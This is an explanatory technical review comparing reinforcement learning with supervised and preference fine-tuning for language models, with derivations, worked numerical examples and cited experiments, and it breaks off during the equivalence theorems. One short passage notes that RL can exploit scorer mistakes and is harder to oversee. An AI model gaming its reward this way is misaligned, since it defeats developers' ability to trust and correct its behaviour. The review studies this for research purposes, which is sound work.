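# Whether reinforcement learning is still needed to fine-tune language models

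## What the dispute is about

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. During post-training, developers fine-tune it in shorter rounds so that it follows instructions and works through problems. Post-training methods fall into two families. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and its relatives, developers collect a set of good, weighted or ranked responses and fit the model to it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses during training, something scores them, and an algorithm updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RL costs more and has more parts that can go wrong, so the dispute is over whether it can do anything that the simpler methods cannot.

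Both camps describe the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Every method in the dispute shifts probability from some responses to others.

### The stages of post-training

The classic sequence comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on a set of about 13,000 prompts. SFT raises the probability of each demonstration, token by token. A demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer but doesn't indicate which other answers would be bad.

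The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The difference between the numbers for two responses represents the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one.

In the last stage, the team used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model. The team also penalized the model for drifting from its SFT version. The version of a model before a training step is called the reference model, and developers usually try to keep the trained model close to it.

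That penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is calculated by drawing samples from the first distribution and averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely each sample is under the first than under the second. The result is zero when the two are identical, and otherwise it can depend on their order. If policy A gives each of two responses half the time, and policy B gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 from A to B and 0.37 from B to A. The RL penalty puts the trained policy first, so it penalises responses that the policy now gives often and the reference model would rarely have given. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but with the data first, which penalises giving low probability to responses in the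 data.

Preference tuning means learning from comparisons, with or without RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Other post-training replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that scores a response by checking its final answer against the known correct answer, which suits mathematics and other tasks with definite answers. Theorists use the word more loosely. Swamy and colleagues also call a reward model a verifier, because it judges responses and does not write them. Researchers most often pair automatic checks with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against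 the rest of the group.

### How the question arose, and what hangs on it

RL from human feedback (RLHF), the InstructGPT recipe, became standard in 2022. A year later, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed training with a classification loss on fixed preference pairs, which they argued pursues the same objective as RLHF. If so, RL seemed to be unnecessary extra work. From late 2024, RL on problems with checkable answers strengthened the case for RL again. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models built for long chains of reasoning, were both trained with on-policy RL. By early 2026, *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described an online RL stage after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as typical for reasoning models. Critics now ask whether SFT on a model's own correct answers could replace GRPO,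 as well as the older question of whether DPO could replace PPO.

The most obvious issue is how much compute RL takes. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations per second for a day) and training the RL model took 60. Both were small beside the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, so the twelvefold difference mattered little. It matters more when the model must write out long reasoning for every sample. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a training recipe for a model that acts in the physical world, calls RL an expensive way to scale reasoning. The recipe uses the model from a first RL stage to generate about a million filtered examples, runs SFT on them, and then returns to RL.

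RL is also harder to run. Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". It involves training several models and sampling from the language model during training. The InstructGPT team chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

The safety concern is that an RL run searches for whatever responses the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to limit this. Oversight is also harder with RL, because a developer can read a fixed data set before training on it but can't read responses the model has yet to write.

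### Three differences under one name

Comparisons between reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually involve three differences at once: where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the loss uses the score.

Offline training uses a data set fixed in advance, while online training keeps drawing new responses from the model as it changes. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model; off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, caution that these two distinctions are related but not identical. A run that samples a large batch and then makes many updates on it is online, yet its later updates use responses from a slightly outdated model. In the standard DPO recipe, the response pairs come from the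 reference model, so they match the policy at the first update and become outdated as training continues. How current the data are is therefore a matter of degree. In one of Chaudhry's experiments, a repeated form of filtered SFT refreshes the sampling model three times, while GRPO refreshes it 300 times.

The source of the training text may matter because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues explain that off-policy text trains the model to continue passages it might never have begun, and can fail to correct errors that appear only in the model's own writing. But off-policy text can also show the model solutions it would almost never have found by itself.

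The choice of training signal is separate from the choice of algorithm. A demonstration has no score, only someone's judgment that it is good. A comparison ranks one response above another. A correctness check returns right or wrong, a reward model returns a number, and in on-policy distillation a teacher model grades every token that the student writes. For example, the experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a correctness rule to sort responses into pairs for DPO and a learned reward model to score responses for GRPO, the reverse of what the methods' reputations suggest. Chaudhry instead ran GRPO with only a correctness check.

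The remaining difference is in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* treats six methods as the same basic step, increasing a token's probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many responses and runs SFT on only the correct or best ones, so a failed response gets a coefficient of zero. GRPO can give a failed response a negative coefficient, which makes it less likely. Reward-weighted regression lies between SFT and RL, since it weights each sampled response by an increasing function of its reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a reward-driven reweighting among several attempts to improve SFT with ideas from RL.

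Extended to eight methods, and with each in its usual form, the scheme looks like this:

| Method | Where the responses come from | What scores them | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed set, from people or a stronger model | Nothing; each is a demonstration | Raises every example equally |
| DPO | Fixed set of pairs | Comparisons | Raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one |
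| Online DPO | Current model | Comparisons, often from a reward model | Same as DPO |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Model at the start of the step, sampled once | Verifier or reward model | Raises the responses that pass; ignores the rest |
| Reward-weighted regression | Sampled responses, fixed or refreshed | Verifier or reward model | Raises each response in proportion to its weight |
| PPO | Current model | Reward model or verifier | Raises responses that beat a learned estimate of the expected score; lowers the others |
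| GRPO | Current model | Verifier or reward model | Raises responses that beat their group's average; lowers the others |
| On-policy distillation | Current model (the student) | Teacher model, token by token | Moves the student's token choices towards the teacher's |

DPO and online DPO use the same loss, so comparing them is a good way to test the effect of fresh data. SFT on human demonstrations and PPO differ in every column, so when PPO does better, that result alone doesn't show which differences are responsible.

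Researchers disagree about what counts as RL. *DeepSeekMath* treats all six of its methods, including SFT, as direct or simplified forms of RL. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) counts SFT on a model's own filtered samples as offline RL. Jiang and colleagues reserve "RL" for online methods. Their definition is more useful here, because counting filtered SFT as RL would leave little to dispute.

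### What the evidence has to settle

The dispute is about whether online RL adds anything once a model has been through offline preference tuning. Swamy and colleagues observe that online methods tend to do better in practice, although there is a reasonable argument that they should not. A reward model can only lose information from the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy creates none. Two kinds of experiment bear on this question and are easy to confuse. One starts DPO and RL from the same SFT model and compares the results. The other runs RL on a model already tuned with DPO. RL could do better than DPO in the first and still add little in the second, if DPO had already captured most of the information in the comparisons.

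The word "add" is also ambiguous. Training might make a model reliable at things it already does occasionally, or it might enable the model to do things it almost never did before. Zhao and colleagues call the first policy reshaping and the second effective support expansion. Either can raise an average score by the same amount.

The fairest test of the simple methods is whether filtered or weighted SFT can match RL with the same prompts and scorer, but it is hard to make the conditions truly equal. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, so, as Chaudhry notes, it implicitly selects prompts of middling difficulty. Even with identical prompt lists, then, the two methods don't train on identical data. An experimenter can equalise the number of sampled responses or the number of training updates, but matching one tends to unbalance the other,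 because filtered SFT may go over its surviving examples several times while GRPO uses each sample once. Tuning also affects the comparison, since a carelessly tuned baseline makes any rival look good.

If RL does outperform SFT under fair conditions, the cause could be the fresh data, the negative examples or the RL objective itself, and each has different practical consequences. If the cause is the fresh data, developers could keep the SFT loss and resample more often. If it is the negative examples, they could use a supervised method that also trains on wrong answers. *NFT* (2025) presents such a loss, with a proof that its gradient equals GRPO's when the data are fully on-policy, so using negative examples does not by itself make a method RL. The advantage can be credited to the RL objective only if it remains when both the data and the treatment of failures are held equal.

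## How each method turns scores into an update

Most post-training methods, with or without RL, can be derived from one objective. Jiang and colleagues write it as expected reward minus a penalty for drift. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives to a response $y$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be its probability under the reference model, and let $r(x,y)$ be its score. Training tries to maximise

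$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the best policy close to the reference model. If $\beta$ is tiny, the best policy depends almost entirely on the score.

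### The target

If the policy may be any distribution at all, the best one has an exact formula. A KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the two terms combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\tfrac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Now define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

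Substituting it gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Two responses to the same prompt with the same score keep their old ratio of probabilities. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero, whatever its score.

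Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The calculation is easy with only three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only A is correct, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With $\beta=0.5$, A's probability is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}=e^2\approx 7.39$, which gives 1.48. B and C stay at 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing 1.48 by the new total, 2.28, gives A a probability of 0.65.

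| Policy | A (correct) | B | C | KL from reference | Objective $J$ at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Target $\pi^*$ | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| Best of 4 samples | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.408 |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.195 |

Best-of-4 sampling draws four answers from the reference model and returns the highest-scoring one. It fails only when all four are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^4$, or 0.41. It has no $\beta$ and needs no training, but comes very close to the optimum here.

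SFT on correct samples alone moves the model towards the last row. Its loss keeps falling as A's probability rises, so that probability approaches 1 unless training stops early. Under this objective, reaching 1 is slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. That isn't necessarily a flaw in filtered SFT, since a developer who trusts the verifier completely may want $\beta$ close to zero, and the target moves towards the last row as $\beta$ shrinks.

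When there are several correct answers, many distributions produce only correct responses. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) proves that the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model is the base model's own distribution, restricted to correct responses and rescaled. For any distribution $\pi$ over correct responses, the divergence from the base equals the divergence from that restricted distribution plus a constant, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the base model's chance of being correct. Rejection sampling produces samples from exactly this restricted distribution, so filtered SFT and KL-penalised RL with $\beta$ approaching zero have the same ideal endpoint.

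Rejection sampling is practical only if the base model succeeds often enough to produce samples to keep. For harder problems, Karan and colleagues start from an expert's solution and repeatedly revise it, using an acceptance rule that favours revisions the base model is more likely to write.

### Reinforcement learning samples from the current model

Since $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, maximising it means minimising the reverse KL divergence, in which the trained policy is the first argument and the target is the second. This divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so an algorithm that follows this objective exactly has to keep sampling from the model as it changes.

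The basic update comes from one line of calculus. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. For each sampled response, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the response's score. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert explains that the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate a response's advantage (how much better than average it is) and how they limit the size of updates.

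Replacing raw scores with advantages, which subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from every score, reduces noise without changing the expected update. The expectation is unchanged because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so this gradient is zero. In the example, a sampled answer B has a score of 0, so without a baseline it produces no update. With a baseline of 0.2, its advantage is −0.2, and the update immediately lowers its probability.

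In a plain policy gradient with 0/1 rewards, successes alone determine the expected direction of the update. Failures, or negative examples, only make the estimate from a finite batch more accurate. Any larger benefit must come from something else, such as how the algorithm weights its prompts or what happens over many updates on the same data.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, which predicts the score that a partly written response will earn. That makes four models in memory, as Lambert counts them: policy, reward model, frozen reference model and value model. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the response was sampled, and $A_t$ the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

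$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With a clip range of $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops producing a gradient once it has become 20% more likely than at sampling time, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. An algorithm can then make several updates on a slightly outdated batch without the policy changing uncontrollably. The clip limits movement within a batch, while the KL penalty limits drift from the reference model over the whole run.

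GRPO drops the value model. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, it computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

then applies the same advantage to every token of response $i$, again with clipping. Suppose that nine of ten responses to an easy problem are right. The standard deviation is 0.3, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.33 and the single wrong one has −3. On a hard problem with one right answer in ten, the right answer has +3 and each wrong one −0.33. The sizes of the ten advantages add up to 6 in both cases, so the two problems carry equal total weight. They would add up to 10 for a problem with five right answers.

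### Weighted and filtered fine-tuning

The KL divergence to the target can also run the other way. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL, is an average over the target's responses. Nobody can sample from the target, but samples from the reference model will do if each one carries a correcting weight. Apart from a constant, the forward KL is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

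This is the ordinary SFT loss with a weight on each response, and it is the version of reward-weighted regression that aims at $\pi^*$. The samples come from a fixed model, so a developer can collect and score them once, then train as with any other data set. In the three-answer example, each sample of A has a weight of 3.24 and each sample of B or C has a weight of 0.44. Failures keep a positive weight and lose probability only because the successes have larger weights.

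A model flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ exactly would converge to it under either order of the KL divergence. Real models can only approximate $\pi^*$, and because the two orders penalise different errors, they favour different approximations.

Implementations often drop the factor $1/Z(x)$. For any single prompt, this only rescales the loss, but prompts share the model's parameters, and without the normaliser they no longer count equally. With $\beta=0.5$ again, $Z(x)$ is 6.75 for a problem that the reference model solves nine times in ten and 1.64 for one that it solves once in ten. A loss without the normaliser therefore gives the easier problem about four times the weight of the harder one, which the original objective does not do. Dividing each weight by the average weight among the samples for the same prompt corrects this with little extra computation.

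Advantage-weighted variants reduce the imbalance between prompts by replacing $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{(r-V(x))/\beta}$, where $V(x)$ estimates the average score on that prompt. With the true average, the total weights in this example become 1.12 for the easy problem and 1.34 for the hard one, so the imbalance nearly disappears. If $V(x)$ equaled $\beta\log Z(x)$, the weights would be exactly those of the target. Unlike the advantages in PPO and GRPO, these weights are never negative, because exponentials are always positive.

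A simpler choice is to use the reward itself as the weight. With 0/1 rewards the failures then drop out, which leaves rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Several methods repeat the round of sampling, filtering and SFT, with fresh samples each time. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) keeps reasoning that ends in the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer. Each round of training restarts from the original model. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps the top-scoring responses in each round. ReST (reinforced self-training) follows each round of sampling with several rounds of SFT, and raises the score threshold for keeping a response with each round of SFT.

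None of these loops needs an explicit KL penalty. *Agent Q* (2024), which applies such methods to agents that browse the web, notes that only the number of training rounds limits drift. Drift can build up quickly in the example with three answers. Suppose each round keeps the best of four samples, even when all four are wrong, and then fits the kept answers perfectly. A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.59 after one round and to 0.97 after two. At $\beta=0.5$, the best place to stop would be just after the first round.

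### DPO fits comparisons

DPO uses the formula for the target in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When two responses to the same prompt compete, it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues kept the reward model's assumption that this difference is the log odds of a preference. They then put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

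$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log odds into a probability. Each update raises $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ by the same coefficient, and the coefficient shrinks as the policy comes to rank the pair correctly.

In the example, the reward gap between A and B is 1, so the assumption implies that people choose A over B 73% of the time. If A wins 73% of the comparisons in the data, the DPO loss is lowest when A is 2.96 times as likely as B, which is the ratio in the target. If A wins every comparison, no finite gap minimises the loss, so training keeps widening the gap and $\beta$ no longer determines where it ends, much as with SFT on correct samples alone.

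The loss also constrains only the responses that appear in pairs. Suppose the data compare A with B and never mention C. A policy that assigns probability 0.1 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.85 to C has a lower DPO loss than the reference model (0.37 against 0.69) because B has fallen further than A, even though the chance of a correct answer has halved. Whether training would produce such a policy depends on the network and the data, but the loss allows it. If the pairs came from the current policy, C would soon make up most of the samples and start losing comparisons.

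### Where filtered SFT and policy gradients part

Filtered SFT and RL look most different on paper when one compares their procedures. For a single step on fresh data they are the same. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and let $p(x)$ be the policy's chance of solving prompt $x$. Correct samples from the current policy have the distribution $\pi(y\mid x)R(x,y)/p(x)$. The average SFT direction on them is therefore

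$$\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)R(x,y)}{p(x)}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The middle expression is the policy gradient for a 0/1 reward, divided by $p(x)$. If we pool the kept samples from many prompts, with the same number of draws for each, every prompt contributes kept samples in proportion to $p(x)$, which cancels the division. The result is the policy gradient on the average success rate, multiplied by one constant for the whole batch. With plain gradient descent, that constant is equivalent to a change in the learning rate.

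The update depends on how the loss is pooled. If a developer first averages the loss within each prompt, so that every prompt counts equally, the update follows $\nabla p(x)/p(x)$, the gradient of $\log p(x)$. Compared with the plain policy gradient, this puts nine times as much relative weight on a prompt with a success rate $p(x)$ of 0.1 as on one with 0.9.

After the first step, the samples are out of date and the two methods' updates begin to differ. If we draw ten samples from each of the two problems above, about nine easy solutions and one hard one survive the filter. Suppose each problem has a single adjustable number, the log odds of solving it. Each kept sample then raises that number by one minus the current success rate. The total is 9 × 0.1 for the easy problem and 1 × 0.9 for the hard one, so the first update is the same size for both, as it should be for a policy gradient,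 even though the data set contains more easy solutions.

If training then raises the hard problem's success rate to 0.5, a fresh draw of ten would yield five correct solutions and a push of 2.5. The old data set still holds only one correct solution to that problem, with a push of 0.5. Easy samples remain nine of every ten kept samples in every epoch, however much the model improves. The model also trains repeatedly on the same solution to the hard problem, while fresh sampling would have supplied different ones.

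Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same separation as a bound that loosens. To use old samples correctly, RL has to weight each one by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. They replace this ratio $u$ with $1+\log u$, which is never larger. Maximising the result is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the successful samples, which is the filtered SFT objective, so filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Before any training, $u=1$, and the bound equals the expected reward and has the same slope. When a response has become ten times likelier, $u$ is 10 but $1+\log u$ is only 3.3.

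They illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, the left one does so half the time, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. Two-thirds of the successful pulls are therefore of the right lever. A model trained on these with SFT pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, while always pulling right would give 1. Something similar could happen in mathematics whenever a flawed line of reasoning reaches the correct answer half the time, because the filter keeps its lucky successes. Resampling from the trained model helps, raising the odds in favour of the right lever from 2:1 to 4:1 in the next round and 8:1 in the one after.

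*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that leaving out failures keeps the policy near the distribution that produced the data and limits progress until the next resampling. But training on failures from a fixed data set is risky. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the probability of an old failure can reduce its loss indefinitely while ruining the model. PPO guards against this by clipping, and a cruder safeguard is to discard the failures.

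### Reweighted SFT

If filtered SFT falls short because it ignores how the policy has changed, reweighting the existing samples might fix it. Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which multiplies the loss on each kept response by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a delayed copy of the policy. Responses that become more likely under the policy then count for more, and the bound tightens as $q$ approaches the policy. In the lever example, the policy ends up pulling right every time. Long responses can make these ratios very large or very small, so the method clips or smooths them.

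The language-model test of iw-SFT used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, iw-SFT scored 66.7% against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same examples, a difference of only three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%. The two were nearly level on MATH500, at 94.8% and 94.4%.

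The weights also differed from those in the derivation. A different model had written the examples, and its probabilities were unavailable, so the experimenters used the starting model as the reference. The ratio therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of a response, not how the policy differs from the model that wrote the examples. It may still be useful, but the lower-bound argument no longer applies to it.

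Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) needs no reference model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin by rewriting SFT on a demonstration $y^*$ as a policy gradient:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. Dividing by $\pi$ inflates that reward when the demonstration is unlikely, which, according to the paper, is why SFT tends to overfit. To correct this, DFT multiplies the loss by $\pi$ and treats that multiplier as a constant when taking the gradient. It does this token by token because the multiplier for a whole response would be tiny (100 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003). With this one-line code change, training maximises the probability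 of each target token instead of its logarithm.

The identity is correct, but the diagnosis is less convincing. *GFT*, by Gan, Pan and colleagues, likewise attributes "gradient explosion" to the inverse probability. But SFT doesn't sample from $\pi$, and the division cancels for the raw output scores that the network converts into token probabilities. SFT pushes up the target token's raw score by one minus its probability, which is never more than 1. A target token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999 under SFT and about 0.001 under DFT. So DFT mainly works by almost ignoring target tokens to which the model gives a low probability. That can help when those tokens are noise or an arbitrary choice of wording, but it is a poor way to teach something new. Wu and colleagues say that conventional SFT may remain the most efficient approach for learning facts.

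They measured large gains after training five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaging accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. The 7B version rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. DFT also beat SFT at all four learning rates tested on the 1.5B model, so a badly chosen rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. Training on better data, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, narrowed the gap, with SFT reaching 29.2% and DFT 38.2%.

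The experiment most relevant to the dispute over RL trained the 1.5B model on its own answers. The team sampled four responses to each of 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these scored 24.0%, and DFT on the same responses scored 35.4%. DPO on pairs from the same samples scored 23.2%. The two online methods, PPO and GRPO, scored 28.7% and 32.0%. If these scores are taken at face value, changing the loss on a fixed data set helped more than sampling new responses during training.

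The comparison between DFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning is sound, since the data and settings were the same. The win over GRPO is weaker evidence, because GRPO used groups of only four and the reported sweeps cover SFT and DFT but neither RL algorithm. The evaluation may also have favoured DFT. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that concentrates its probability on its likeliest tokens can score higher without having learned any more mathematics. DFT encourages this concentration. If 60% of the demonstrations continue with one token and 40% with another, the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces that split, but DFT's gradient favours putting all the probability on the more common token. Similarly, in the lever example, maximising log-likelihood makes the policy match the proportions in the data, whereas maximising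 expected reward makes it always take the better option.

Wu and colleagues found more tokens with probabilities near the top and bottom of the range after DFT. The tokens at the bottom were mostly connecting words and punctuation. PPO, GRPO and DPO also moved probabilities toward both extremes, but much less.

They also ran iw-SFT in their own set-up. DFT had the higher average on four of the five models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where iw-SFT averaged 39.6% and DFT 37.2%. Neither way of reweighting is clearly better on this evidence.

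DFT has been less reliable outside mathematics and code. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) report that it helps in some reasoning domains but is unstable in other tasks. They treat DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression and attribute the instability to drift. As the policy moves steadily away from the reference distribution, the weights become erratic and fewer and fewer examples effectively contribute to the update. They propose adding a KL penalty to the weighted loss.

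*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model with DFT's weights and a KL penalty against a frozen copy of the base model. Unlike the penalty in the RL objective, this one puts the reference model first in the KL divergence. It is also calculated on the tokens of the fixed data set, so it can't measure drift in responses that only the trained model would write.

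## When theory says online and offline training should agree

In preference tuning with a learned reward model, all the information about human preferences comes from one fixed set of comparisons. By the data processing inequality, passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose some of this information but can't add any. Sampling new responses doesn't add any either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person. Training the policy directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well as training with a reward model. Swamy and colleagues present this argument before questioning it.

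With unlimited computing power, RL could find the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any responses, because generating a response only appends tokens.

But the argument considers only how much information there is, not how hard it is to use. Swamy and colleagues compare using that information to solving a Sudoku puzzle, which gets easier as more cells are filled in, even though the original clues already determine the solution. The argument also applies only when the scores come from a model trained on the same data. A program that checks a fresh answer against the correct one adds information that the earlier data lacked, as does a person who ranks fresh responses. The argument therefore doesn't apply to RL on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

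### The equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues turn the informal argument into theorems. They start from one objective for both routes:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the SFT loss when the data are demonstrations. When the data are comparisons, it measures how well the policy predicts which response was preferred. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. The simplest theorem assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is a uniform distribution. The penalty then becomes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability.

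Any policy can double as a reward model if we score each response by its log probability, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Now suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies can. The offline route picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log probabilities best predict the comparisons. The first stage of RLHF picks the reward function that best predicts the same comparisons, under the same loss and from the same set of functions. It must therefore arrive at $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The RL stage then maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is

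$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{H}(\pi)=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

This is highest, at zero, when $\pi=\hat\pi$. RL ends up at the policy that the offline route had already found.

For example, suppose response A beats response B in three out of four comparisons. Offline training makes A three times as likely as B. In online training, the reward model learns a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, between their scores, and RL with the entropy bonus turns that gap back into odds of three to one.

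A second theorem shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when the reference model is included again. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. This assumption is needed because the DPO optimum is the product of the probabilities of the policy $\hat\pi$ and those of the reference model, rescaled. A network that can represent both factors might not be able to represent their product.

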